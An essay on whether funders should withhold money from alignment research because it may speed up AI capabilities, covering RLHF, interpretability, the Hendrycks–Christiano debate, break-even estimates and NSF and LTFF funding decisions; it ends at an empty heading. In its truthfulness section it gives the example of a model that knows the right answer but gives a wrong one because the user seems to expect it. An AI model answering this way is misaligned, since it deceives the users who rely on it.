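# Capabilities externalities as a reason to leave alignment research unfunded

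## What a capabilities externality is and why it matters to funders

A capabilities externality, or spillover, is an increase in general AI ability or in the speed of AI progress that safety research causes as a side effect. Some funders and researchers see this as a reason to give certain kinds of alignment research little or no money, because they think that powerful AI is dangerous and that the research would bring it sooner.

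InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2022, shows how such a side effect arises. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI had people write examples of good answers and rank several of the model's outputs, then trained GPT-3 further on both. InstructGPT followed instructions better, made up facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text. The same people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which other companies build on its models.

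*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* describes its method as a way to align language models with human intent. The method also produced a better product. Whether it made the models more capable depends on the measure. On public academic language tests, they did about as well as GPT-3, with some small losses. On the kinds of requests customers send, a model trained this way did better than GPT-3 at less than a hundredth of its size. Someone worried about how soon powerful AI arrives, and how much money flows into building it, would find little reassurance in the argument that the training only made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

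### The terms

Alignment research, a part of AI safety, is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits that their designers intend. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, count alignment as one of four parts of the field, alongside robustness against attacks and unusual situations, monitoring for hazards, and reducing risks in the society around the system. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simpler test, under which a project counts as safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Good safety work can pass this test and still have harmful side effects, such as speeding up AI development.

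General capabilities are abilities, such as reasoning, planning, coding and accurate prediction, that are useful for almost any task. No single test measures them all, so Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest using proxies such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, or a system's score in Atari video games.

A researcher starts with model A and wants a higher score on some measure of safety. Model B has the higher score and the same general ability as A. Model C has the higher score but also more general ability, and this extra ability is the capabilities externality. C's safety score alone does not show whether the world is better off, because a smarter model may avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if its goals are bad or somebody misuses it.

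In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Economists usually treat the spillovers of research as a reason to pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety, arguing that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. The capabilities externalities objection instead treats a spillover as a reason not to fund alignment research, because the objectors expect the research to make AI more capable and expect that to do harm.

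Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT and later ChatGPT, is one of three kinds of research that come up often in this dispute. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which outputs they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs the second scores highly. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so training on preferences about summaries, answers and code can amount to training for general intelligence.

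Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities (*Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). Alignment researchers hope to use this knowledge for purposes such as detecting deception, and engineers could use it to build better networks.

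Agent scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Safety researchers build it to find out what a model could do if somebody set it to work on its own. A company that wants to sell an AI agent needs much the same software.

### Where the idea came from

Concern about capabilities externalities is older than the term. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that the world probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can still influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before new biological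 weapons.

Two points in the 2002 paper are in tension with later uses of the idea. Bostrom classed developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, at least in most hands. By analogy, an alignment project that helped safety and capabilities equally would not be a concern. He also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting, because its early arrival could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Brian Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, later favoured caution, out of concern that fast development would produce extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before society had worked out how to use them well.

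Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the side effect its current name in 2022, and they cite Bostrom when they urge researchers to improve safety "differentially". Bostrom ranked whole technologies, such as vaccines and weapons, which are distinct from each other, but Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the principle to a single method in a single paper, where the safety gain and the capability gain may be the same improvement described in two ways. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by being right more often, stating its confidence more accurately or honestly reporting what it represents internally, and being right more often is also a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure both effects and, if they want to be careful, avoid capability gains altogether, though they add that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves.

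### How spillover happens

Safety research advances capabilities most directly when companies use its techniques in their products. RLHF is the usual example, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both purposes, calls it the most prominent.

An insight can also suggest a better design, even if nobody reuses the original researchers' tools. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, compare this with medicine, which improved as biologists understood the body better. In AI, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate the words of a text to one another, with several fundamental improvements to models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language-model design whose inventors drew on interpretability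 findings. Its author doubts that the design will bring powerful AI much closer, but takes the case as a warning about publishing.

Safety research sometimes advances capabilities by making a model profitable, even when it doesn't make the model more intelligent. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody can profit from such a robot, but once safety research has removed the fault, the manufacturer can sell it, and the profits attract investment in the next model. Because this mechanism applies to nearly any safety research that works, including research with no effect on capability tests, it is a poor guide to which projects a funder should refuse.

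Finally, a demonstration can draw attention to something that others had overlooked. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), a set of secrecy rules for a company working on alignment, covers new techniques for training networks faster. It also forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture is interested in a technique that has already been published, on the reasoning that a published idea may go unused until a respected group shows that it thinks the idea is worth trying.

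### The argument for withholding money

None of this yet tells a funder what to do. The argument from spillover to an unfunded project needs four premises:

1. The project would increase general capabilities or make powerful AI arrive sooner.
2. Less time before powerful AI arrives means a higher risk of catastrophe.
3. The harm from this lost time is greater than the project's benefit to safety.
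4. Withholding the money would prevent the harm.

If all four claims hold, the funder should not fund the project. But the claims are different, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Researchers can partly measure whether a project speeds up AI by running its method on capability tests as well as safety tests, as Hendrycks and Mazeika ask them to. These tests will catch a method that directly makes a model smarter, but they will miss an insight that an engineer picks up three years later. Studying that kind of effect requires looking at the history of past techniques and who used them. Hobbhahn and Chan found very few capability gains that came from interpreting particular networks. They warn that this record may be a poor guide to the future, since interpretability has so far been too weak to help anybody much, and they expect tools that are better for alignment to be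 better for capabilities too.

Estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, one person guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 percent. Another doubted that Gwern, a widely read independent writer on AI, had accounted for even 1 percent of that progress, and thought 0.1 percent was probably too high as well. These guesses are compatible, since publishing norms affect many researchers and Gwern is one person. A funder considering a single grant application is closer to the second case.

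The claim that lost time raises risk rests mostly on theory, because nobody can observe what would have happened with a slower AI industry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence, uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, safety research extends the range of systems that people can handle safely, while AI research as a whole extends what systems can do. If development goes twice as fast, the next generation of AI arrives in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use the current one for safety work. The conclusion that this raises risk assumes that researchers would use the extra time well and that the other dangers of waiting are smaller. Bostrom, who shares the concern about catastrophe, rejected the second assumption in his 2002 case for early superintelligence.

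Comparing harm with benefit is harder still, because it requires measuring both in the same unit. The available evidence is mostly expert judgement. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, one respondent feared that work on predicting new AI capabilities might enable enough dual-use progress to cancel its safety benefit. By contrast, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, another writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for good software that let everyone look inside their models. Neither offers a calculation, and funders will usually have to decide using guesses like these.

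Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even if a technology is certain to come, funding can affect when it comes, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that these things matter. *Differential technological development*, a summary written for the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this argument as a reply to the familiar objection that refusing funding changes nothing because somebody will build any feasible technology. Bostrom also remarks that scientists hardly ever use this objection against an increase in their own funding.

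This reply shows that a refusal can matter. Whether a particular refusal would matter depends on whether another funder would step in, whether a company is already doing the same work, and how quickly others would think of the idea. This is somewhat awkward for Hendrycks and Mazeika, who argue that safety researchers have no need to advance capabilities because so many other people are doing it. The more people are doing it, the less a small alignment project is likely to add, and the less a funder prevents by turning it down.

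### Forms of restraint

Declining to fund a project is only one way to try to limit spillover, and people who agree about the risk often disagree about which way to choose. If a funder declines, the researchers may find money elsewhere or take the idea to a company.

Researchers can also decide not to do the work. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda, two interpretability researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, both lean towards this for the riskiest projects. They think work too dangerous to publish is usually not worth doing, since something safer is available. Skipping a project gives up its whole safety benefit, which is tolerable only if the alternative is nearly as good.

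A third possibility is to do the work and keep the results private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adopted non-disclosure as its default. *Has Private AGI Research Made Independent Safety Research Ineffective Already?* raises the worry that researchers outside such organisations work without knowing what insiders know. Secrecy also doesn't prevent all of the spillover, since OpenAI's customers would still have had the better model if the company had never published its paper on InstructGPT.

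Researchers can also share results only with trusted groups, rather than withholding them entirely or publishing them. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend this for interpretability results with high potential for capabilities, and would publish the rest widely. Nate Soares of MIRI, another of the people they asked, would go further. If everyone could coordinate, he would build a large interpretability community whose members shared freely only with each other and promised not to use their findings to advance capabilities for now. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but notes that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

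Conjecture restricts secret projects to named individuals and private ones to particular groups, because it is hard to trust many people with a secret. According to its policy, if each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 percent. At 95 percent each it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. A funder whose main fear is publication can still fund the work on condition that the results go first to a short list of people.

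## Two rules for deciding: avoid spillover or weigh it

Funders need a way to decide which projects call for restraint, whichever form it takes. Dan Hendrycks, first author of the paper that named capabilities externalities, thinks safety researchers should pick work with as little spillover as possible. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, thinks they should estimate the spillover and accept it when the safety gained is worth it. The two argued about this online after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

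### Avoiding spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim of safety research as improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". By that standard, a project that improves safety a lot and capabilities a little could be good. Hendrycks agrees, but he doesn't want researchers to choose projects that way. He borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) and a decision procedure (how to decide what to do). For example, someone might believe that a lie is right whenever it does more good than harm, and still do better by resolving never to lie, because people misjudge the harm when a lie would suit them.

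Hendrycks thinks safety researchers are in a similar position. They are unsure what their work will lead to, their employers compete to build the most capable models, and people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do. A researcher at an AI company who is asked whether a project's safety benefit outweighs its capability gain will usually say yes. Hendrycks also thought that if every newcomer makes a private estimate as the field grows, the line between safety work and capabilities work blurs, and he believed this had already happened on some alignment teams. If the goal is instead to leave general capabilities roughly where they were, other people can check whether a project meets it.

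*Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of essays that Hendrycks co-wrote, allows that an exception to the rule might become acceptable if safety research could no longer advance without capability gains, but says the field had not reached that point. Hendrycks and Mazeika think researchers who want more capable systems for studying long-term problems should wait until others build them. They are also unconvinced by teams that want to race ahead because they believe their own motives are pure. They doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, or that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

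Following the rule often means narrowing a goal. Hendrycks's main example is truthfulness, which he splits into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident.

Hendrycks counts calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the wrong answer and gives "Sydney" with complete confidence is honest, but inaccurate and badly calibrated. A model that internally represents the answer as Canberra, but gives "Sydney" because the user seems to expect it, is accurate but dishonest. The second model can be made honest without new knowledge of the world, but making the first accurate requires adding knowledge, which makes a model better at almost everything. Hendrycks warns that a system built purely to seek truth would amount to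 a general research assistant, which people would probably use for capabilities research.

Even honesty research may have some spillover. Hendrycks notes that a lie detector could uncover knowledge a model has but doesn't show, and that somebody might use this to draw out more advanced abilities. He suggests that techniques aimed at the model's concept of truth, rather than at what it knows, might avoid the problem.

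He narrows the goal of teaching human values in much the same way. He would have researchers teach models lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality, rather than people's preferences about summaries or films. If a model needs to predict an action's results to judge whether the action is ethical, it should use the predictive ability it already has. He also recommends research on making models averse to gaining power. This aversion tends to make models slightly less capable because it closes off some of their options, and he admits that it is hard to imagine a military wanting such models.

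### Weighing spillover

Christiano doubted that these areas were as free of spillover as Hendrycks believed. Unreliability keeps companies from using AI for many purposes, so research that makes models more robust or stops them from confidently stating falsehoods also makes them easier to sell. Christiano expected much of the progress on safety to come from solving problems that people already have, and companies pay to solve those.

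Hendrycks replied that a more valuable product is not necessarily a more capable one. For example, he said that research on resisting deceptive inputs typically lowers a model's ordinary accuracy. The two were partly measuring different things, since Hendrycks asked whether a method makes models smarter and Christiano asked whether it helps the AI industry grow. A funder worried about timelines has reason to care about both effects, though Hendrycks considers the commercial one much smaller.

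Christiano's own rule is roughly:

value = safety progress − X × timelines acceleration

X is the number of units of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of capability progress, where a unit of either is an amount that takes similar labour to discover. Christiano compares a mixed project, which yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities, with a clean project, which yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. The mixed project is worth 10 − X and the clean one is worth 1, so the mixed project is better whenever X is below 9. Anyone who prefers the clean project must believe that a unit of capability progress does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good.

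If X is below 10, both projects have positive value, and a funder with enough money for both should fund both. A literal safety-capabilities ratio would instead rank the clean project above every project with any spillover, however small the clean project's benefit, because it has no capability gain to divide by.

Someone very worried about timelines could set X at 50 and use the same formula to turn down most mixed projects. Christiano complained that people who wanted to avoid spillover had not produced plausible calculations of this kind. He thought they were treating spillover as if it were morally prohibited, though most of the good arguments for prohibitions don't apply to it. In his view, avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

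He was more sympathetic to a narrower restriction, that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models sooner just to study their safety problems. The capability gain in that case is deliberate and therefore larger, and most of the research can wait until such models exist. But if researchers avoid every topic with spillover indefinitely, some of the easiest and most useful safety work never gets done.

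### Whether people can be trusted to weigh it

Hendrycks's case depends on how badly people weigh spillover in practice. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a history of such misjudgments in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that because the future could go many ways, a researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which a favoured project helps.

One of Ngo's main examples is the argument from overhangs, meaning unused potential in hardware or existing models that somebody could later exploit suddenly. Some safety researchers argued that using it up early would make later progress slower and less abrupt. This argument only works if something else limits progress later. Ngo says people tended to assume the limit would be whichever input they had not yet decided to speed up. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress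 in algorithms would help with a hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of hardware.

Ngo compares such reasoning to that of an investor who thinks the market is in a bubble but expects to sell before it bursts. He advises researchers to choose as if they were deciding for many people at once. This is a useful check, but it doesn't by itself favour avoiding spillover. If 500 projects each bring powerful AI forward by an hour, the total is about three weeks, but the world also gets the safety benefits of all 500. Thinking about the whole group changes the answer mainly when the benefits overlap, or when everyone makes the same mistake in their own favour, which is what Ngo and Hendrycks fear.

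*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), an essay from Conjecture, takes a similar view of deliberate capabilities work. Investors, publishers of papers and the press all reward capability gains, and any one group can pursue them without other groups' agreement. The essay therefore argues that such work needs an overwhelming case, because merely plausible cases are easy to find. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the people around him had instead wanted him to work on safety. He also expected many alignment researchers to feel uncomfortable about contributing to a catastrophe, or to prefer mathematics and philosophy to engineering. If he is right about his colleagues, some of them may be biased towards *over*estimating spillover. The same could be true of a grantmaker whose friends all worry about timelines and would never criticise them for refusing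 a grant.

### How much spillover there is

Christiano guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety, and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He reasoned that adding 10 percent more people to capabilities research might make progress only about 3 percent faster, because researchers crowd each other and because progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers are trying to do something else, so their effect should be smaller. It would be below 1 percent if they were less than a third as good at speeding up AI as people who do it on purpose. Christiano called this a rough argument and said that the facts of a particular case could overturn it.

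A longer calculation from the same debate puts a price on the effect, using three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers.
- B is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, as a share of what the same person would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
- C is the number of months of safety progress that would make up for one month of acceleration.

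In a month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by A × B months. The harm as a share of the benefit is therefore A × B × C. With A between 1 and 10 percent, B at 10 percent and C at 10, the harm is between 1 and 10 percent of the benefit. The person who proposed this calculation thought the true figure was nearer 1 percent, because better chips, experience with products and other factors also shorten timelines. But avoiding 30 percent of safety topics might do two to four times as much damage as shrinking the whole field by 30 percent, since returns diminish as more people crowd into the remaining topics.

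B matters most to the disagreement. People who worry about spillover often seem to put B at around 100 percent, or at 1,000 percent for good alignment work, because they think the best safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas. If A is 10 percent and C is 10, a B of 100 percent makes the harm equal to the benefit, and a B of 1,000 percent makes the harm ten times the benefit.

Some assumptions behind the estimate of under 1 percent are weaker in 2026. One is that computing power limits what ideas can do. Ngo reports that several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress takes off without more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but if it happened, a safety technique that made models better at research could speed up all the progress that followed.

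The size of the industry suggests the opposite. According to Ngo, AI investment accounted for 39 percent of the growth in US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. A typical safety project is a tiny part of an effort that large, and AI systems that can do research make that effort even larger.

The estimate also assumes that safety researchers aren't trying to advance capabilities. Ngo's history includes many people who did try, in the name of safety, such as those who pushed OpenAI and DeepMind to build larger language models. Christiano agreed that such people may have mattered, and gave the training of GPT-3 as his main example, but he didn't count it as a side effect of safety research. Under 1 percent still seems a reasonable starting point for an ordinary safety project, but it is a poor guide to projects that deliberately build stronger models or make AI systems better at research.

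### A break-even case

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the field does 1,000 researcher-years of safety work a year, and a funder is considering a project that would add as much safety progress as 5 average researcher-years. If powerful AI arrives a day sooner, the world loses a day of safety work, which is 1,000 ÷ 365, or about 2.74 researcher-years. This is X in Christiano's formula, with safety measured in researcher-years and acceleration in days. The project is worth funding if it brings powerful AI forward by less than 5 ÷ 2.74, or about 1.8 days.

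Suppose that safety research as a whole speeds up AI by 1 percent, the top of Christiano's range, or 3.65 days a year. An ordinary project that makes up 0.5 percent of the field would account for about 26 minutes of that, roughly a hundredth of the break-even amount. On these numbers, the funder needs to worry only about projects with around a hundred times the average spillover for their size. Some may well exist, since a few ideas spread far more widely than most.

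The margin is much smaller under other assumptions. A lost day comes off the end of the period before powerful AI arrives, when the field may be larger. If the field is doing 5,000 researcher-years of work a year by then, the break-even point falls to about 9 hours. Governments and companies would also have used that day to prepare. If all the useful preparation together is worth ten times as much as the safety research, as C assumes, the break-even point for a field of the original size is a little over 4 hours. With both changes, the break-even point is about 53 minutes, only twice the spillover of the ordinary project.

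A funder also won't know in advance how much a project will speed up AI. A 1 percent chance of bringing powerful AI forward by six months is equivalent in expectation to bringing it forward by 1.8 days for certain, and funders can easily overlook that risk when most such projects turn out to be harmless. The calculation leaves out what others would have done anyway and any benefits of getting powerful AI sooner. It also treats all researcher-years as interchangeable and assumes that the project would deliver the promised safety progress.

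In its essay, Conjecture also raises the problem that small early gains might compound. Shah replied that if progress is exponential, a funder can ignore compounding and just count the time saved. If capabilities double every year, a one-off gain of 5 percent saves about 26 days, whether it comes now or in five years. Capabilities then stay about 26 days ahead of where they would otherwise have been, even as the gap in capabilities grows.

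Another participant in the discussion suggested that early gains might matter more if growth were faster than exponential. In the simplest such model, the growth rate rises in proportion to capabilities, and a 5 percent gain cuts the time left until powerful AI by just under 5 percent. That is nearly six months if powerful AI is ten years away, but only about 17 days if it is one year away. People who expect AI to speed up its own development have some reason to use such a model, and so to worry more about early spillover than Shah suggested.

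### Time that more people cannot replace

Nate Soares of MIRI rejects the idea that researcher-years can make up for lost time. In *a note about differential technological development*, he argues against people who defend their research by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most research defended this way does more harm than good.

He imagines that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can run in parallel, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, losing two years is fatal because the remaining 24 are too few to solve any of the four problems, even if the world gets all 900 years of parallel work in return.

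Spread evenly over 25 years, 1,000 researcher-years is 40 a year. Someone using the break-even method would therefore value two lost years at 80 researcher-years and think that gaining 900 in exchange was well worth it. But no single value of X can be right in Soares's model, because losing the first year does no harm, as 25 years remain, while losing the second leaves too little time to succeed.

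Soares thinks observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, since many people can do it at once, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds is mostly serial. He compares this conceptual work to Einstein's work on general relativity, and suggests that a field may sometimes need a new generation of researchers to replace a flawed way of thinking. He also finds that skilled newcomers to alignment tend to pursue new research directions, so four times as many people don't finish the same job in a quarter of the time.

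The person who made the A × B × C calculation disagreed, saying Soares had offered no real evidence for the distinction. The historical examples make it plausible that some problems need long, uninterrupted thought, but they don't show that alignment is one of them. The argument is also weaker if timelines are short. If powerful AI is five years away, a 25-year research programme will fail with or without an extra two weeks, unless something slows AI down by decades or greatly speeds up the research.

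Soares also weighs spillover against benefits rather than simply avoiding it, but he treats serial time as the scarce resource. He is fairly positive about some theoretical research on the nature of minds and optimisation, even though it might advance capabilities, because he thinks it makes serial progress and that the people doing it are more likely to keep dangerous results to themselves.

Which period gets shorter may also matter. One reader of Soares's essay cared most about the time between people understanding the basic shape of powerful AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. The reader guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. At the higher figure, cutting a week from a two-year period would lose about one part in 7,000 of that value. Even that tiny fraction would be enormous in absolute terms, so a funder would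 still need to compare it with the project's benefit on the same scale. Another reader thought that superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone had that understanding, which would leave no such period to protect.

### Safety work with no spillover

Some people go further and argue that safety research can increase risk even if it adds nothing to general capabilities, for example by making a dangerous system acceptable to its owner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company will release a system if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent. Safety research lowers that chance from 8 percent to 4 percent, so the company releases the system. Without the research, the world would have avoided that 4 percent risk, at least until somebody else released something similar. If the company would have released the system at 8 percent anyway, the same research halves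 the risk.

Companies may be too willing to accept such risks because most of the harm would fall on other people. They may also misjudge the size of the risk, particularly if a system can look safe until it suddenly isn't. When failures come gradually, partial progress on safety is more likely to help. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that even a system that does exactly what its owner wants can be dangerous, since the owner might be a dictator or a doomsday cult.

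*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) focuses more on who adopts the research. It argues that without regulation, cautious companies add each new safeguard and slow down. Reckless companies ignore the safeguards and pull ahead, then attract more investment and use their better models to develop the next ones faster. The essay recommends spending much more on policy work, ideally without cutting research.

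Its author thinks the weakest part of the argument may be the claim that safeguards slow companies down. Customers may prefer safer products, a careless company may lose time recovering from its own failures, and some safeguards may cost very little.

Hendrycks accepts that improving safety could bring dangerous AI sooner, because safety is commercially valuable. He considers this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thinks that objecting to every possible acceleration would rule out too much, including talking about the risk of extinction, which draws attention to AI and could attract investment. He would rather focus on general capabilities, which researchers can measure and which he believes matter most.

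This is a good answer to anyone who would reject research for causing any acceleration at all. But Hendrycks accepts the commercial side effect because it is small, which is the kind of weighing he distrusts elsewhere. The answer also doesn't really address the worry about uneven adoption, which concerns who leads rather than how fast the whole field moves. Avoiding spillover could even make uneven adoption worse. A reckless company has a strong reason to adopt a safety method that also improves its product, as RLHF did, and much less reason to adopt one that makes its models averse to power and somewhat less useful.

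## What funders have declined and for what stated reasons

There is little public evidence that funders have turned down alignment research because of capabilities spillover. Some researchers have advised them to do so, and one government programme had a rule resembling a spillover test. But when funders explain why they rejected a project or discouraged a topic, they usually say that the work looked unpromising or that they couldn't judge it.

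### NSF's rule on accuracy

The nearest thing to a written test for capabilities spillover comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In 2023, it issued *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a $20 million call for proposals, in partnership with two private funders, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). NSF refused to consider projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

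Suppose a team wants to reduce the dangerous mistakes made by an AI system that reads medical scans. The rule excludes the project if the team plans to make the system more accurate by training it on more scans, but the project is eligible if the team plans to make the system detect scans unlike any in its training data and pass them to a doctor. Hendrycks makes much the same distinction between calibration and accuracy.

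The forum post announcing the grants, *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, described research with high capabilities externalities as explicitly out of scope. One reader replied that the rule was narrower, and that it wasn't clear NSF would exclude work that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, or interpretability tools that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

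NSF's rule concerns how a project makes a system safer, and a project can have large side effects on general capabilities without depending on them for its safety benefit. NSF even said that safety might require methods for improving a system's performance by directly adapting its internal logic. Applicants had to describe the system's components, the rationale for their approach, a safety plan and a way to validate it, but none of these four sections required an estimate of the effect on general capabilities.

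The projects NSF later funded include work at Harvard on mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour. NSF does not publish the proposals it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how often the rule changed a funding decision.

### Refusals at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund, makes many small grants to people working on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. In 2023, Linch, one of its grantmakers, published anonymised examples of rejected applications in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. One application had plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements, but Linch and colleagues could not tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research.

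None of the examples is quite a refusal over capabilities spillover. In the closest one, the grantmakers couldn't find a safety benefit in the first place. The other applicants had problems such as unoriginal ideas, poor results from an earlier grant, or signs of dishonesty. Linch wrote that the fund mostly rejects projects because the expected results don't justify the cost.

The fund usually doesn't publish its reasons for rejecting a particular application. It may have relied on confidential information, and Linch worried that publishing a subjective judgement would discourage good applicants and lead other funders to copy it. The fund could therefore have rejected some applications over capabilities spillover without anyone outside it knowing.

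The Long-Term Future Fund left some good projects unfunded because it had too little money. According to *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, it was unsure of its future income, so it put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had passed its bar. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a later list of fictionalised borderline cases, the fund told donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

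In 2023 a prospective donor wrote publicly that they would give the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) between $300,000 and $400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities. Linch replied that nobody could promise a donation would do more good than harm, and doubted that any attempt to improve the long-term future had much more than a 60 or 70 percent chance of doing so.

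Linch thought the LTFF's grantmakers paid more attention to capabilities spillover than most large funders with similar aims, though the grantmakers disagreed about how much weight to give it. A donor with good judgement who cared above all about avoiding spillover might still do better giving independently, because the fund was also looking for large benefits. The fund had not kept good track of its past harmful grants. Linch sometimes warned colleagues about risks in grants they were considering, but may never have warned them about capabilities.

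Another of the fund's managers argued that refusing grants could itself advance capabilities. He knew of people interviewing for capabilities jobs at the AI company Anthropic because they wanted secure work close to safety and could find little else. He thought a grant would make many of the people he would like to fund less likely to join such a company.

This argument can be combined with B from the earlier calculation, which is a safety researcher's effect on capabilities as a share of the effect they would have by working on capabilities directly. If B is 10 percent and a rejected applicant has more than a 10 percent chance of taking a capabilities job instead, refusing the grant would be expected to advance capabilities more than making it. That chance would have to be higher if the company would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If B is 100 percent, refusing a grant can't advance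 capabilities more than making it.

### The advice on RLHF

The most direct advice to withhold money came from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022), he considered, among other questions, whether researchers should improve RLHF itself, for example by making it work with fewer human judgements. He thought such research probably helped alignment but might also boost capabilities. He advised people to do it privately, or at least not to promote their results widely to raise more money, and added: "I normally don't recommend that projects of this type be funded."

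He was much keener on research that uses RLHF as one part of a larger scheme. One example is recursive oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Another is combining RLHF with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. He expected a large fraction of the best alignment research to look like this.

One reader asked where the difference came from, since improving RLHF could also help with oversight. A company with $100,000 to spend on human judgements could buy 10,000 quick ones from ordinary people at $10 each, or 500 careful ones from experts at $200 each. If researchers made RLHF work with a twentieth as many judgements, the company could use only experts. The reader expected this expert supervision to be at least as good as several rounds of AI-assisted oversight by hurried lay people.

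The reader also pointed out that the schemes Buck favoured have spillover too. At the time, Google was probably holding back its language models partly because they sometimes produced offensive text, and adversarial training might fix that better than more efficient RLHF would.

The researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, objected that Buck's favourable verdict on these schemes was his most controversial claim and the one that mattered most for decisions, yet he hadn't directly justified it. Buck had said that he wrote the post quickly and didn't have time to justify everything in it. The objection is a good one, because if both kinds of work have spillover, spillover alone can't explain why only one deserves money. Buck's advice makes more sense if the larger schemes do more for safety, or if companies were less likely to develop them without help.

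People close to the funders knew about this advice. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote a few words of the post, and Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker at the LTFF, commented on a draft. There is no public record of either funder rejecting a particular RLHF project because of this advice.

### What Open Philanthropy offered to fund in 2025

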